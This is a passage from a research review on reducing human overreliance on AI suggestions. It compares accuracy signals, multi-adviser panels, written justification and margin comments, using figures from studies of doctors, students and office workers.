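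Researchers could test the technical route directly by training the same model twice, with and without the AI-written text, but that text is hard to remove. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram classed about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human, so a filter based on it would leave most of them in the collection meant to contain only human writing.

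## Remedies: friction, accuracy signals and interface design

Developers can try to correct a model directly, but attempts to make summarisers more faithful have often improved one measure and worsened another. Most other remedies leave the model unchanged and change what happens when a person decides whether to use its output. They give the person more information about the model, show more than one answer, make accepting an answer take more effort, or change where the model's text appears.

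A good remedy has to lower acceptance of bad output more than acceptance of good output. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 suggestions are flawed, and a warning makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept any suggestion. On average, they reject 2 more flawed suggestions but also 18 more sound ones.

A remedy that passes this test can still do more harm than good, because sound suggestions usually outnumber flawed ones. If 10 of every 100 suggestions are flawed, and a remedy lowers acceptance by 30 percentage points for flawed suggestions and 5 for sound ones, people accept 3 fewer flawed suggestions and 4.5 fewer sound ones. The remedy is then worthwhile only if accepting a flawed suggestion does at least 1.5 times as much harm as missing a sound one.

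### Telling people how reliable an answer is

General warnings have not worked well. For example, a notice about bias did not stop a slanted assistant from changing writers' opinions. A more specific signal did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues. In the trial, 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

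The control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This figure is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the remedy passes the test. The doctors may have scored about 15 points higher on the three flawed cases and the same as before on the three sound ones. But a gain of 25 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 10 on the sound ones would give nearly the same average. If one recommendation in ten were flawed, which is more realistic, that second pattern would lower the average score by 6.5 points.

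Under the trial's registered plan, the light is red when the three models' average confidence in the recommendation is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it is above that, and green only at 100 percent. If the usual accuracy were 90 percent, ratings of 95, 95 and 60 would average 83 and turn the light red, so one low rating can be enough to warn the doctor.

The light gives no such protection when the rating models share the adviser's error. If all three rate a wrong diagnosis at 95, the doctor sees orange, which suggests the answer is more reliable than usual. Suppose each model overlooks 30 percent of the adviser's errors. About 3 percent of the errors would get past all three models if their misses were independent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but 30 percent would if they all overlooked the same ones.

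The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also gave the advice. This overlap may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers chose the errors and GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to make them. In ordinary use, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and it might well rate them highly. The trial therefore tested the traffic light under favourable conditions.

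Other signals affect reliance on right and wrong answers differently. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a model that expressed uncertainty and more on one that gave explanations, while sources helped them reject wrong answers. Sources are the most promising of these because people can check an answer against them, but the checking has to be easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A link to the relevant paragraph should therefore help more than a link to a forty-page document.

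### Showing more than one answer

A second answer might weaken the anchoring effect of the first. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers with 348 people. Participants made a prediction, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, then saw the advice and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 35 of 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

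Panels of three either agreed or split two to one. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Task | Wrong majority: all three agree | Wrong majority: one dissents | Right majority: all three agree | Right majority: one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Whether someone wants a second date | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

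A dissenting adviser made people more independent in all three tasks. For reoffending and dating, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 33 points and acceptance of right advice by 22 or 23, so dissent passes the test. For income, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 39 points and acceptance of right advice by 44, so dissent narrowly fails. These differences are uncertain because only about 30 people did each task with three advisers. Dissent also arose naturally instead of being assigned at random, so the cases that divided the panels may have been harder.

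The first column shows that when all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, people who had been right gave up their answer 79 percent of the time. A panel of language models that tend to make the same mistakes could be just as persuasive.

People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7 percent against 70.6) and the dating task, but five advisers brought no further benefit. When five advisers split three to two, seeing their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

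People may also fail to use disagreement unless they know what it means. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some participants saw the separate predictions behind an AI's advice, each based on a different kind of data. Agreement between the predictions made them follow the advice more, but disagreement didn't make them override more of its errors. They weren't told to treat disagreement as a warning. A red light gives people that instruction, which may be an advantage over just showing several opinions.

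A single model can also offer several answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The ranges in the table cover cases where the model's explanation was right and where it was wrong.

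| Format of the advice | Followed GPT-4's first answer when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The list fails the test badly, because it more than doubled acceptance of wrong answers without raising acceptance of right ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. But the list's wrong answers may have been more believable, since GPT-4's first answer was wrong in only four to seven cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones.

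Step-by-step reasoning did best and was the only format with a statistically significant gain. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with this format and in 13 with the list. Lay people who assessed skin images, by contrast, had followed more wrong answers when a language model explained them. The difference may be that radiologists know enough to notice a faulty step.

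A ranked list also differs from a set of contrasting options, because the order implies a recommendation. An email program could instead offer the manager two replies in no particular order, one that apologises for the delay and one that thanks the client for their patience. The manager would then have to think about the tone. But both replies would come from the same model, and both could leave out the invoice.

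### Making acceptance take more effort

Bhat and colleagues found that writers often accept suggestions because that takes the least effort. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as a checklist in an aircraft or operating theatre. In the best-known experiment with AI, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that steps such as delaying the AI's answer or showing it only on request reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. Having people answer before seeing the AI's answer is another such step, and it protected trainee teachers from misleading advice.

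Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports the clearest success. Students in a data science course at an American university wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to it. Four were deliberately flawed. They cited an invented theory, proposed irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or recommended an unsuitable structure. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to do the same and briefly explain each decision in writing. One student in the second group didn't finish.

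Students who wrote reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, while those who only clicked accepted 65 percent. The students who wrote reasons did not accept fewer of the sound suggestions. They accepted 86 percent, compared with 81 percent for those who only clicked, a difference that could be chance.

Making students decide on each suggestion separately did not help on its own. Without giving reasons, 31 percent of them accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32 percent of students who could accept everything at once. Among those who wrote reasons, 16 percent still accepted everything, often with comments such as "it's reasonable". Every student had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes.

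Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true, while 18 objected solely that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. Those 18 might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument. Tao and colleagues also worry that the exercise mostly helps students who already know the subject.

Excluding students who accepted every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with written reasons and two without, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. That adds about 37 minutes per 100 suggestions. Students who write reasons accept 12 fewer flawed suggestions per 100 if half are flawed, as in the experiment, but only about one fewer if 5 are flawed. Written justification makes most sense where errors are common or a single error has serious consequences.

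A well-chosen question may take less effort. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before the final decision, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced acceptance of flawed work most and didn't increase mental workload. Asking both kinds of question brought no further benefit.

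Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two kinds of question by user ratings would pick the weaker remedy. The questions about assumptions also led people to change their view of a draft's readiness more often. These changes show that people reconsidered, but they could have become too critical of sound drafts, so the result doesn't settle whether the questions pass the test.

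Extra steps can also direct people's effort to the wrong activity. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their area. Half of the pairs used Microsoft's assistant Copilot however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan on a video call and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript. Their plans scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the pairs who used Copilot freely, and 27 percent of these pairs produced no document, compared with 4 percent of those who used it freely.

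The protocol may not be responsible for the whole gap. The pairs who had to follow it worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning. A language model graded the plans and favoured longer ones, and adjusting for length reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Many pairs couldn't arrange the call, but even the 22 pairs who followed the protocol as intended averaged only 12.5.

The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted bad suggestions, so it can't show whether the protocol passes the test. It does suggest that the protocol failed because people put the extra effort into coordinating instead of checking, and because Copilot wrote the first draft with less information about the company than the employees had.

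### Moving the model's text

A program can also place the model's advice next to the text it concerns, rather than add a step. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) compared a chat window with comments in the margin of a Word document. (The program's name refers to attaching a comment to a passage, not to anchoring in judgement.) Twenty-two people used both versions to revise essays written for an American college admissions test.

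When they corrected grammar, wording and style, participants changed 22.5 percent of the document with the chat and 6.8 percent with the comments. They pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments, partly because the chat's replies averaged about 300 words and the comments only 29. When participants reorganised the whole essay, they changed similar amounts with both versions.

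Participants felt more in control and more like the main contributor with the comments than with the chat. One said the chat "just did a mass edit and I didn't know what was going on". But the comments took more work, and participants rated the mental demand at 81, compared with 52 for the chat.

Giving people a partial suggestion instead of a full answer may have a similar effect. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people's writing moved closer to the AI's when the AI gave full answers than when it gave partial suggestions. However, the AI gave full answers on an analytical task and partial suggestions on a creative one, so the task may explain the difference.

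Neither experiment tested whether people rejected more bad advice than good. Smaller changes keep more of the writer's text, which limits both the damage from a bad rewrite and the benefit of a good one. Marginal comments should at least make it easier to notice when a suggestion reverses a claim, because the writer sees the proposed change next to the original sentence.

None of these remedies deals directly with omissions. Having to justify every sentence in a draft reply does not prompt a manager to notice that the draft leaves out the client's question about the invoice. An email program could list the client's three questions beside the draft and link each to the sentence that answers it, so the manager would see that the invoice question has no answer. The program might overlook a question, but the manager could check the list against the client's email in a few seconds.
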